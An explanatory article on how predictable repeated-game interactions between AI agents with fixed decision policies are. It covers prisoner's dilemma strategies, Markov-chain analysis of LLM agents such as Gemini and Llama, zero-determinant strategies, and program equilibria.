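# How predictable are interactions between AI systems with fixed decision policies?

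## What a fixed policy is and what it means to predict an interaction

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its situation and chooses what to do next. Many agents now make that choice with a language model, a neural network that produces text. When two such agents deal with each other repeatedly, as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might on an online marketplace, each reacts to what the other did before. An agent has a fixed decision policy if the rule it uses to choose its actions stays the same throughout the interaction, even if the actions vary.

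If two agents have fixed policies and nobody interferes, an observer may be able to forecast every move they will make, or only how often they will cooperate and what each will earn on average. How much the observer can forecast depends on what they know about the agents and on what counts as a successful forecast. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has exact terms for both.

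### Games, histories and policies

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
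|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who meet once and care only about their own payoffs will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. It is the only one in the single-round game, because in any other outcome at least one player would do better by switching to defection.

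In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds and add up their payoffs. Taking turns exploiting each other earns each player an average of 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Because the game repeats, a player can base its action on what happened earlier. An agent's history is everything it has observed so far, including its own and the others' past actions and any messages. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every history the agent may have seen. Game theorists call a policy a strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) defines a strategy for this game in the same way, as a map from the record of past rounds to a probability of cooperating.

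A policy covers far more situations than any one game reaches. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 histories after one round and 16 after two. A complete policy for ten rounds has to cover 349,525 histories, and any one game passes through only ten of them. Many well-known policies are much smaller because they use only the previous round. Such a memory-one strategy needs five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) lists the best-known ones in this form. In the table, CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected.

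| Strategy | Rule | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other's last action | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until someone defects, then defects for good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5, changes it after 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
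| Forgiver | Defects only when it has just cooperated with a defector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All six policies are fixed. A tit-for-tat player may cooperate for fifty rounds and then defect, but it is still applying the same rule to a new history. These six are also deterministic, since every entry is 0 or 1, but a fixed policy can involve chance. One of the opponents in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) is a generous tit-for-tat player that cooperates after a defection 10 per cent of the time.

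### How a language model is a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The observer does not have five numbers that specify these probabilities.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) sets out the steps from history to action formally. Write h for the history and θ for the model's weights, the numbers in the network that training has set. A function ψ turns the history into a text short enough for the model's context, the stretch of text it can take in at once, for instance by cutting or summarising. The probability of a whole answer y, made up of the tokens y₀ to y_K, is then a product with one factor per token:

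π_θ(y | h) = π_θ(y₀ | ψ(h)) × π_θ(y₁ | ψ(h), y₀) × … × π_θ(y_K | ψ(h), y₀ … y_K₋₁)

Finally, a parser, written in ordinary code, extracts an action from the answer. The probability that the agent cooperates after history h is therefore the total probability of all answers that the parser reads as "cooperate". These action probabilities, specified for every history, fully meet the definition of a policy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) simplifies this by limiting the answer to a single token, so the distribution over that token is the policy.

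The policy therefore includes the network, the prompt (the instructions that the model receives), the function that shortens the history, the sampling settings and the parser. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), if the parser cannot interpret an answer, the program prompts the model once more and records a defection if that also fails. The results would therefore not distinguish a model that rambled from one that chose to defect.

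A model's output can vary even at temperature zero. Temperature is the main sampling setting and controls how far sampling strays from the most probable token, so at zero the same input should in principle give the same output. But when Pal and colleagues used that setting and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fifty times what to do after a round of mutual defection, it chose to cooperate 21 times. An observer outside the company that runs the model can sensibly describe this agent as cooperating after mutual defection with a probability of about 0.4.

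Some experiments do not call the language model during the interaction. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extracts a model's choice probabilities for every possible state of an agent's memory, stores them in a table, and simulates the agents from the table. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the model writes a Python program that maps the history of the game to cooperation or defection, and the program plays the game. These are the clearest cases of a fixed policy because the entire rule exists in readable form before the first round.

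### What "externally uninfluenced" can mean

Researchers call a model frozen when its weights no longer change. A frozen model can still be influenced through its prompt, so frozen weights don't guarantee a fixed policy. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a game between two frozen models in which a sender sees an object and sends one message, and a receiver has to pick out the object. An optimiser rewrites parts of their prompts during the game, so the pair can learn a code without any change to their weights. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) includes the list of prompts in its symbol for the policy, so a change to the prompts counts as a change of policy.

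When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Try to get more points than the other agent" to an otherwise neutral description of the game, four of their five models switched to defecting always or almost always.

For the purpose of prediction, an interaction is free of outside influence if nobody retrains the agents or changes their instructions or the software around them, no human approves or corrects their actions, and no third party adds text to their context. An agent that reads web pages or email takes in text from third parties, which may change its choices as much as a new instruction would. An observer would then also have to predict what those third parties write.

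Agents with fixed policies can still influence each other. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) used a procedure that has since become common. A program turns the payoff table into written rules, adds the history of the game so far and a question, and sends the text to both models. Each returns one choice. After each round, the program adds both choices and both scores to each player's history and sends out the longer text, for ten rounds in total. One model's output in round three is therefore part of the other's input in round four. The pair is closed to outside influence, but each model is exposed to the other's choices, and a language model can change its behaviour a good deal in response to what it reads, even though its weights stay the same.

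### Predicting from policies and predicting from rationality

An observer who knows both policies can compute what will happen. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, states the general fact: a set of policies, one for each player, fixes exactly one probability distribution over all possible courses of the game. For two agents with policies p and q, the probability that the actions run x₁y₁, x₂y₂ and so on up to round T is

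p(x₁ | h₁) q(y₁ | h₁) × p(x₂ | h₂) q(y₂ | h₂) × … × p(x_T | h_T) q(y_T | h_T)

where each hₜ is the history before round t. Take tit-for-tat against always defect. The first round gives 0 and 5, every later round gives 1 and 1, and after ten rounds the scores are 9 and 14 with certainty. (For memory-one strategies with probabilities between 0 and 1, a Markov chain does the same work.) Nothing in the calculation requires the players to be sensible. It works equally well for a policy that throws its payoff away.

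The second approach doesn't use the policies. The observer assumes that each player pursues its own payoff and expects the others to do the same, then looks for a Nash equilibrium. This is attractive because it needs only the payoff table, which is often public when the policies are not. It can work well for a single round. For example, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

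When both players know the game will last ten rounds, the equilibrium forecast is just as definite. Both defect in round ten because no later round can be affected. Since nothing in round nine can then change round ten, both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Pal and colleagues told five models from four companies that the game would last exactly ten rounds and paired them in all fifteen ways, including each with itself. Four of the models cooperated in every round of every game, and OpenAI's GPT-5 defected only in the last round. Doubts about an opponent's rationality would break the chain of reasoning for earlier rounds, but they can't explain cooperation in the last round, where defecting is best whatever the opponent does. An observer who knew the models' policies could have predicted their moves. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer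 ones may reason further back.

When the players don't know which round will be the last, the problem is instead that there are too many equilibria. Suppose the game stops after each round with probability w, so that it lasts 1/w rounds on average. Two grim trigger players who cooperate throughout expect 3/w points each. A player who defects at once against grim trigger gets 5 points in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, for an expected total of at most 5 + (1 − w)/w. Cooperation is at least as good whenever w is no greater than one half. In the version that Singh and colleagues ran with w = 0.05, two grim trigger players are therefore in equilibrium, at 3 points each per round. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at 1 point each per round. An observer who knows only that the players are rational can't predict which of the two equilibria will occur.

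Kang offers a reason to keep the equilibrium approach anyway. The paper proves that agents who learn about their opponents from the history, and respond well to what they have learned, will eventually play close to some Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. The proof assumes that the opponent's true strategy is among the finitely many the agent considers, and it excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. It also does not establish when this will happen or which equilibrium the agents will approach. In the paper's experiments with the reasoning method that the theory describes, the model only picks the opponent's likely strategy from a menu, and the surrounding program works out the reply. The theorem therefore supports a claim about how agents of a certain design will eventually play, which is much weaker than a forecast of what two particular agents will do next week.

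In practice, an observer often has only a record of the agents' past choices, without their policies or much confidence that they are rational. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) forecasts how seven frontier models would behave in new scenarios from their behaviour in five to ten others. The forecasts explained about half of the variation on average (an R² of 0.51), and 70 per cent at best. This method belongs with the policy-based approach, but it uses an estimate of the policy instead of the policy itself.

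### Paths and averages

Even an observer who knows the policies perfectly may be able to forecast some things about an interaction and not others. A path prediction gives the exact sequence of actions, while an average prediction gives frequencies or mean payoffs over many rounds or runs. The observer can make both if the two policies are deterministic, as with tit-for-tat against always defect. If chance is involved, the exact path quickly becomes hard to predict, even though the averages can remain predictable.

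In the extreme case, two players each choose every move by tossing a fair coin. Ten rounds can then follow any of 1,048,576 equally likely paths, so a prediction of the exact path is almost certain to fail. Yet each player's expected payoff is exactly 2.25 a round, the mean of the four possible payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1). The observed average will typically differ from that figure by about 0.6 in one ten-round game and by about 0.1 over thirty games. Experimenters tend to measure averages like these. For example, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* runs thirty games per condition and measures average payoff and cooperation rate.

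An average score can be a poor prediction of a single game. Suppose two grim trigger players each open with cooperation only 90 per cent of the time and follow the usual rule afterwards. In 81 per cent of ten-round games, both open with cooperation and each earns 30. In the rest, at least one player defects in the first round, both defect from then on, and each ends with 9, 10 or 14. The average over many games is about 26.5, but no single game produces that score. Someone affected by a single interaction between two particular agents would want the whole distribution of scores.

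## Computing the outcome when both policies are known

An observer who knows both policies could calculate the probability of every possible sequence of moves by multiplying the probabilities of the individual moves. But the number of sequences quadruples with each round, so nobody could list them all for a game of a thousand rounds. If the policies depend on only a limited part of the past, the observer doesn't need the list, because the same situations keep recurring.

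### Deterministic policies end in a cycle

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In a repeated game, each state prescribes an action, and the other player's action determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and moves to the one that matches the other player's last action. Win-stay lose-shift also needs two. It keeps its state after a payoff of 3 or 5, which it receives exactly when the other player cooperates, and changes state when the other player defects.

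Economists have used these machines to measure how complicated a strategy is. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies players who want the highest average payoff and, among the machines that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) uses the same measure to analyse which pairs of machines are in equilibrium. Computing the outcome for two known machines is easier than working out which machines the players would choose.

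Suppose one machine has n states and the other has m. Together they can be in at most n × m different pairs of states, so some pair must occur twice in the first n × m + 1 rounds. The current pair determines both actions and the next pair, so everything that happened between the two occurrences repeats forever. The observer therefore has to work through at most n × m rounds to know the whole path, however long the game lasts. The long-run average payoff is the average over one cycle.

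Take a tit-for-tat player against a win-stay lose-shift player that, unlike the usual version, opens with defection. Here n × m is 4.

| Round | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 2 | Defects (it got 5) | Defects (it copies) | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates (it got 1) | Defects (it copies) | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects (it got 0) | Cooperates (it copies) | 5, 0 |

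In round 4 both machines are in the same states as in round 1, so the three rounds repeat and each player averages 2. If the win-stay lose-shift player had opened with cooperation, both would have cooperated forever and averaged 3. The same two rules therefore have two cycles, and the opening move determines which one the players enter. Other pairs play a few rounds that never recur before settling into a cycle. When a tit-for-tat player that opens with defection meets grim trigger, each exploits the other once, and from round 3 on both defect.

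The bound grows quickly with the size of the machines. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained machines with sixteen states. Two of these machines may need up to 256 rounds before they repeat, but their matches lasted only 200.

The number of states in a machine also doesn't determine the length of its memory. Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019), in *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, give the example of a two-state machine. In one state it always cooperates, in the other it copies the other player's last action, and it switches states each time the other player cooperates. After a long run of mutual cooperation, an observer who knows this rule but missed the start of the game can't tell which state the machine is in, or whether it would answer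 a defection with a defection. To predict the machine, the observer needs its current state or a complete record of the game.

Some policies are not finite automata. Gaffney and colleagues mention a player that cooperates as long as the other has cooperated in at least half of all rounds. This player needs a running count with no upper limit. A language model that receives the full history is similar, because its input gets longer every round and never repeats. If the surrounding software shows two deterministic models only the last two rounds, there are 16 possible records and the play must soon cycle. With the last ten rounds, there are 1,048,576 possible records, so the cycle may take much longer to appear. If the policies can be any computer programs, no procedure can work out the outcome for every pair.

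### Two memory-one strategies

When the policies involve chance, the observer can compute the probability of each outcome in each round, but can't predict a single sequence of outcomes. If both players use memory-one strategies, the probabilities for each round depend only on the outcome of the previous round, so the sequence of outcomes is a Markov chain. It has four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the first player's action.

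The first player cooperates with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ after CC, CD, DC and DD, and the second player with probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄. Each player's probabilities are listed with its own action first, so the first player's CD is the second player's DC. The row for CD therefore uses q₃, and the row for DC uses q₂. Each entry below is the probability of moving from the outcome on the left to the outcome at the top.

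| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| **CD** | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
| **DC** | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| **DD** | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

This is the transition matrix M. If the row v holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in one round, then vM holds them for the next round. A stationary distribution is a set of four probabilities that the matrix leaves unchanged:

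v = vM, with v(CC) + v(CD) + v(DC) + v(DD) = 1

Its entries are the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes. The average payoffs per round follow directly:

first player: 3v(CC) + 5v(DC) + v(DD)

second player: 3v(CC) + 5v(CD) + v(DD)

Glynatsi and Knight (2019) point out in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* that this method removes the need to simulate the game. They also prove that a player's average payoff is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in that player's four probabilities. A player who knows the opponent's policy can use this formula to search for the best reply.

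If all eight probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, there is exactly one stationary distribution, and the chain approaches it whatever the opening moves were. If some are 0 or 1, there can be several, and then the opening matters, as it did for the two machines above. Pal and colleagues handle this case by computing the probability that play ends up in each set of outcomes it cannot leave. For example, suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate in the first round with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. They cooperate forever with probability 0.24, defect forever with probability 0.24, and otherwise take turns exploiting each other. The expected payoff is 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.52 × 2.5 = 2.26 per round.

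The same matrix also works for games of limited length. If the game stops after each round with probability w, round t takes place with probability (1 − w) to the power t − 1. Pal and colleagues weight each round accordingly and get an average payoff per round of

w × v₁ × (I − (1 − w)M)⁻¹ × g

Here v₁ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round, I is the identity matrix, and g is the column of payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1.

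### Gemini against Llama

Pal and colleagues estimated memory-one strategies for language models, each from fifty answers per situation. The strategies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B are enough to work out a complete example.

| | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

With Gemini as the first player, the transition matrix is as follows.

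| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CD** | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| **DC** | 0.0052 | 0.0148 | 0.2548 | 0.7252 |
| **DD** | 0.2352 | 0.1848 | 0.3248 | 0.2552 |

The DC row, for example, applies after Gemini has defected and Llama has cooperated. Gemini then cooperates with probability 0.02 and Llama with probability 0.26, so both cooperate with probability 0.02 × 0.26 = 0.0052.

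The row for CC shows that mutual cooperation is absorbing, meaning the two models never leave it once they reach it. They can reach it from every other outcome, so the only stationary distribution puts all its weight on CC, and each model averages 3 points a round in the long run.

The long-run average doesn't tell the observer how long the models take to get there. Llama always opens with cooperation, so the game starts at CC with probability 0.82 and at DC with probability 0.18. Let T(CD), T(DC) and T(DD) be the average number of further rounds until mutual cooperation from each of the other outcomes. One more round always passes, and then the wait continues from wherever the chain has moved:

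T(CD) = 1 + 0.98 T(DC) + 0.02 T(DD)

T(DC) = 1 + 0.0148 T(CD) + 0.2548 T(DC) + 0.7252 T(DD)

T(DD) = 1 + 0.1848 T(CD) + 0.3248 T(DC) + 0.2552 T(DD)

Mutual cooperation doesn't appear on the right because the wait from there is zero. The solution is T(CD) ≈ 10.2, T(DC) ≈ 9.2 and T(DD) ≈ 7.9. If Gemini defects in round one, the models need about 9.2 further rounds on average to start cooperating. The wait is long because the only likely route to cooperation is from mutual defection, where both models must choose to cooperate in the same round. The chance of that is 0.42 × 0.56, or about 24 per cent. If only one cooperates, the other exploits it, and they usually return to defection.

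The time it takes to reach mutual cooperation varies widely. When Gemini opens with defection, a little over half of games reach mutual cooperation within seven further rounds, but in 35 per cent the models are not both cooperating even in round ten. Over ten rounds, Gemini scores 28.9 on average in these games and Llama 16.0, whereas each scores 30 if Gemini opens with cooperation. Someone relying on Llama in a short interaction would therefore care much more about Gemini's first move than about the long-run average of 3 per round.

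Putting the matrix above into Pal and colleagues' formula gives average payoffs per round of 2.996 for Gemini and 2.967 for Llama in games with a stopping probability of 0.01, which last 100 rounds on average. These agree with the 2.996 and 2.97 that Pal and colleagues report.

The waiting time is also sensitive to the estimates. Fifty answers leave much uncertainty about a probability near one half, and Pal and colleagues give intervals of 0.29 to 0.56 for Gemini after mutual defection and 0.42 to 0.69 for Llama. The average wait after an opening defection by Gemini is about 16 rounds if both probabilities are at the bottom of their intervals and about 6 if both are at the top. The long-run payoff is 3 in both cases.

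### Small errors can change the long run

That long-run payoff also depends on each model always cooperating after mutual cooperation. Suppose instead that every intended action has a small probability ε of turning into its opposite, for example because a parser misreads an answer. The observer can include such errors by replacing each probability p with p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, after which no entry is exactly 0 or 1.

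Two tit-for-tat players who both open with cooperation average 3 without errors. With errors, their long-run average is 2.25 for any ε above zero and below one half. After one player defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies that in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting until another error occurs. That error is equally likely to return them to mutual cooperation or move them to mutual defection, which also lasts until another error.

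The three patterns of play are therefore mutual cooperation, alternating exploitation and mutual defection, and only errors move the players between them. When errors are rare, the players leave mutual cooperation at a rate of 2ε per round, since either player can make the mistake, and they leave mutual defection at the same rate. They move from alternation to each of the other patterns at a rate of ε. These rates balance when the players spend half of their time alternating and a quarter in each of the other patterns. The average payoff is then 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25, the same as for two players who choose their moves by coin toss. A smaller ε makes all moves between patterns rarer in the same proportion, so the shares of time stay the same.

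Two win-stay lose-shift players recover from a mistake by themselves. If one defects by mistake, it gets 5 and keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both get 1 in the next round, so both switch back to cooperation in the round after that. The mistake lowers the average payoff per player by 0.5 points in the round where it happens and by 2 points in the next. Errors occur at a rate of about 2ε per round, so the long-run average is roughly 3 − 5ε, which approaches 3 as errors become rarer.

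The table gives the long-run average payoff per round when a policy plays against a copy of itself. The generous tit-for-tat player cooperates after 10 per cent of defections.

| Policy | No errors | 1% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.91 | 2.67 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 2.95 | 2.78 |
| Grim trigger (memory-one form) | 3 | 1.04 | 1.19 |

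Without errors, each pair of the four policies cooperates in every round, so their play doesn't reveal which policy is which. The policies differ in how they react to a defection. Quick recovery from a defection isn't an advantage against every opponent. Against a player that always defects, win-stay lose-shift tries cooperation every other round and averages only 0.5, while tit-for-tat averages close to 1.

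Harper and colleagues saw a similar effect with many more strategies. They ran tournaments among 176 strategies, each repeated 50,000 times, with and without a 5 per cent chance that an action is flipped. DBS, a strategy designed to cope with noise, rose from twelfth to first in median payoff when the flips were added.

The error rate ε determines how soon errors matter. For two tit-for-tat players with an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected payoff falls from 2.90 in round ten to 2.38 in round one hundred. Ignoring rare errors can therefore have little effect on predictions for a short game but make them quite wrong for a long one.

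The same holds for Gemini and Llama. With a 1 per cent error rate, mutual cooperation is no longer absorbing, and a stray defection by either model starts another long spell of conflict. The probability of mutual cooperation in the stationary distribution is then 84 per cent, and the average payoffs are 2.94 for Gemini and 2.70 for Llama. Fifty answers are too few to rule out errors of this size, because even when a model cooperates in all fifty, the interval that Pal and colleagues give for its true probability of cooperating extends down to 0.93.

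### What one known policy fixes

An observer may know one agent's policy and nothing about the other's. If the known policy is memory-one, it still fixes one relation between the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes, whoever the opponent is. Over a long game, a player must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. In terms of the first player's probabilities, this means

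(1 − p₁)v(CC) + (1 − p₂)v(CD) = p₃v(DC) + p₄v(DD)

The left side is how often the player switches from cooperation to defection, and the right side is how often it switches back. The opponent's policy doesn't appear in the equation and may have a memory of any length.

For Gemini's estimated policy the equation becomes v(CD) = 0.02v(DC) + 0.42v(DD), where v(CD) is the share of rounds in which the opponent exploits Gemini, v(DC) the share in which Gemini exploits the opponent, and v(DD) the share in which both defect. This holds whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent that always defects, only CD and DD can occur, so the equation determines how often each does. The opponent exploits Gemini in about 30 per cent of rounds and averages 2.18, while Gemini averages 0.70. Against most other opponents, many outcomes satisfy the equation.

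For some policies, the equation becomes a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. William Press and Freeman Dyson found these policies in 2012 and named them zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in their proof. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts their result that a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce such a relationship. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* also describes a special case, called an equalizer, in which the player fixes the opponent's long-term payoff.

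Take a player that cooperates with probability 2/3 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 1/3 after DD. Its equation, multiplied by three and with everything on one side, is

v(CC) + 3v(CD) − 2v(DC) − v(DD) = 0

The four frequencies add up to 1, so adding two times their sum to the left side adds 2 to the right:

3v(CC) + 5v(CD) + 0v(DC) + 1v(DD) = 2

The left side is now the opponent's average payoff, so the opponent gets 2 per round in the long run, whatever strategy it uses.

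| Opponent | Opponent's average | Equalizer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0.75 |

An observer who knows that one player uses this strategy can predict the other player's average without knowing anything about that other player. The observer can only place the equalizer's own average within a wide range. Other equalizers can hold the opponent to any average from 1 to 3, but no player can fix its own payoff in this way, because doing so would require probabilities below 0 or above 1.

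The prediction is also useful for games of moderate length. The number of times the player switches in one direction can differ from the number in the other by at most one, so with this equalizer the opponent's expected average is within 3/T of 2 after T rounds. The gap is at most 0.3 after ten rounds and 0.03 after a hundred.

Tit-for-tat is also a zero-determinant strategy. Its equation is v(CD) = v(DC), meaning that each player exploits the other equally often, so tit-for-tat and any opponent receive the same long-run average payoff. An extortionate strategy enforces a less equal relation. If a player cooperates with probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after the four outcomes, its average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times its opponent's. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which earns it 1.91 and the extortionate player 3.73.

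*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs that used zero-determinant strategies. The programs controlled the relation between the two players' payoffs as predicted, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. The games were long and the participants knew that their opponent was a computer, so they had time and a reason to give in.

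Extortion is much less profitable against opponents that do not give in, even though the relation between the payoffs still holds. In the tournaments that Harper and colleagues ran without noise, one extortionate strategy outscored about 151 of its 175 opponents on average, yet it was not among the fifteen strategies with the highest payoffs. Its policy guaranteed it a multiple of its opponent's gain, so it gained little when its opponent gained very little.

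According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the definition of an extortionate strategy requires a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating. Estimated probabilities will almost never satisfy it exactly. The equalizer above still nearly fixes its opponent's average score when its probabilities are slightly off. If 1 per cent of its actions are flipped, an opponent that always cooperates averages 1.99 instead of 2, and one that always defects averages 2.02.

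## When policies are programs that read or simulate each other

Two players who look back one round can be modeled by a Markov chain with four states, one for each possible outcome of that round. If they look back k rounds, the chain needs 4ᵏ states, one for each possible history of those rounds. That is 1,024 states for five rounds and more than 10³⁰ for fifty. The same calculation works in principle, but the table of transition probabilities would be too large to store.

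A language model's context can hold many more rounds than that. If the record of one round takes 20 tokens, a context of 8,000 tokens holds 400 rounds, which can play out in more than 10²⁴⁰ ways. Messages make the number larger still, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of a thousand tokens.

An observer who can run both agents doesn't need the table, because they can simulate many games and count the results. A thousand games are enough to estimate the probability of cooperation to within about three percentage points, however long the agents' memory is, though an outcome that occurs once in several thousand games probably won't appear. So a long memory makes forecasting harder but not impossible. Forecasting is more fundamentally difficult when an agent's action depends on the other agent's code.

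### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action for its player. The players may meet only once, so a program bases its choice on the opponent's code instead of the opponent's past actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose which programs to submit.

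Suppose both players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets a payoff of 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which it can't be when the players choose their actions directly.

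An observer can predict the result by comparing the two programs' source code, but the cooperation is fragile. In episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University points out that an extra space in one of the programs would make both defect.

Knowing that the players are rational helps predict the outcome even less here than in the repeated game. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets at least what the others cannot prevent it from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. In an example from Oesterheld, one player always cooperates while the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, they average 1.8 and 3.8 respectively. The first player accepts this because the other program would respond to any change by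 always defecting.

### Programs that run each other

A program could respond to the other program's behaviour rather than to the exact text of its code. The obvious design is to run the other program and copy its action. Let A and B be two programs of this kind.

1. A runs B to find out what B does against A.
2. The simulated B runs A to find out what A does against B.
3. The simulated A runs B again, and so on.

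When two programs each simulate the other before choosing an action, the simulations never end and neither program returns an action. Even an observer who has read both programs in full has no action to predict. Either program would return an action against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects, so the problem comes from pairing the two.

A cutoff gives the game a result, but that result depends on what the surrounding software records for the run it stops. Suppose the software stops the chain after 100 nested runs and records a defection for the last one. Every program further up copies that defection, so both players defect. If the software records cooperation instead, both cooperate. The observer therefore has to know this default as well as the two programs, just as they have to know what a parser does with an answer it can't parse.

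### What the halting problem rules out

A and B will clearly never finish. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will finish, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no single method can do this.

The argument carries over to games. Suppose a program F could take any two programs and always correctly report which action the first will choose against the second, or that it will never choose one. A player could then write a program that runs F on itself and its opponent, defects if F forecasts cooperation, and cooperates otherwise. Whatever F forecasts for this program is wrong, so no such F can exist.

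Rice's theorem extends the result by showing that no general method can decide any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as cooperating at least once with an opponent that always cooperates. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) wanted their programs to detect whether an opponent's action depends on its private random numbers. Because of this limit, they had the programs check only whether the opponent accesses those numbers, which a computer can observe while the opponent runs.

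Both theorems concern a method that has to work for all programs. They don't prevent an observer from forecasting a particular pair, and they don't apply if every run has a known maximum length, because the forecaster can run the program to the end. Tennenholtz guarantees a maximum length by using a programming language without loops. A program then can't run its forecaster F and do the opposite of what F predicts, because running F would take it past the limit.

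Most experiments with language models are of this bounded kind. If the software caps the length of each answer and the number of rounds, the game always ends, and anyone who can run both agents can sample its outcomes. The remaining obstacles are the cost of the runs and access to the agents. An agent that can write and execute code without a time limit can do whatever a general program can, so a game with it is not guaranteed to end.

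### Cooperation by proof

A program can also reason about another program without running it. Oesterheld credits the idea to a 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, and on AXRP he describes an easy version. The program searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When it meets a copy of itself, both halves of the statement are about the same code, so the proof is trivial, and an extra space in one copy doesn't change that.

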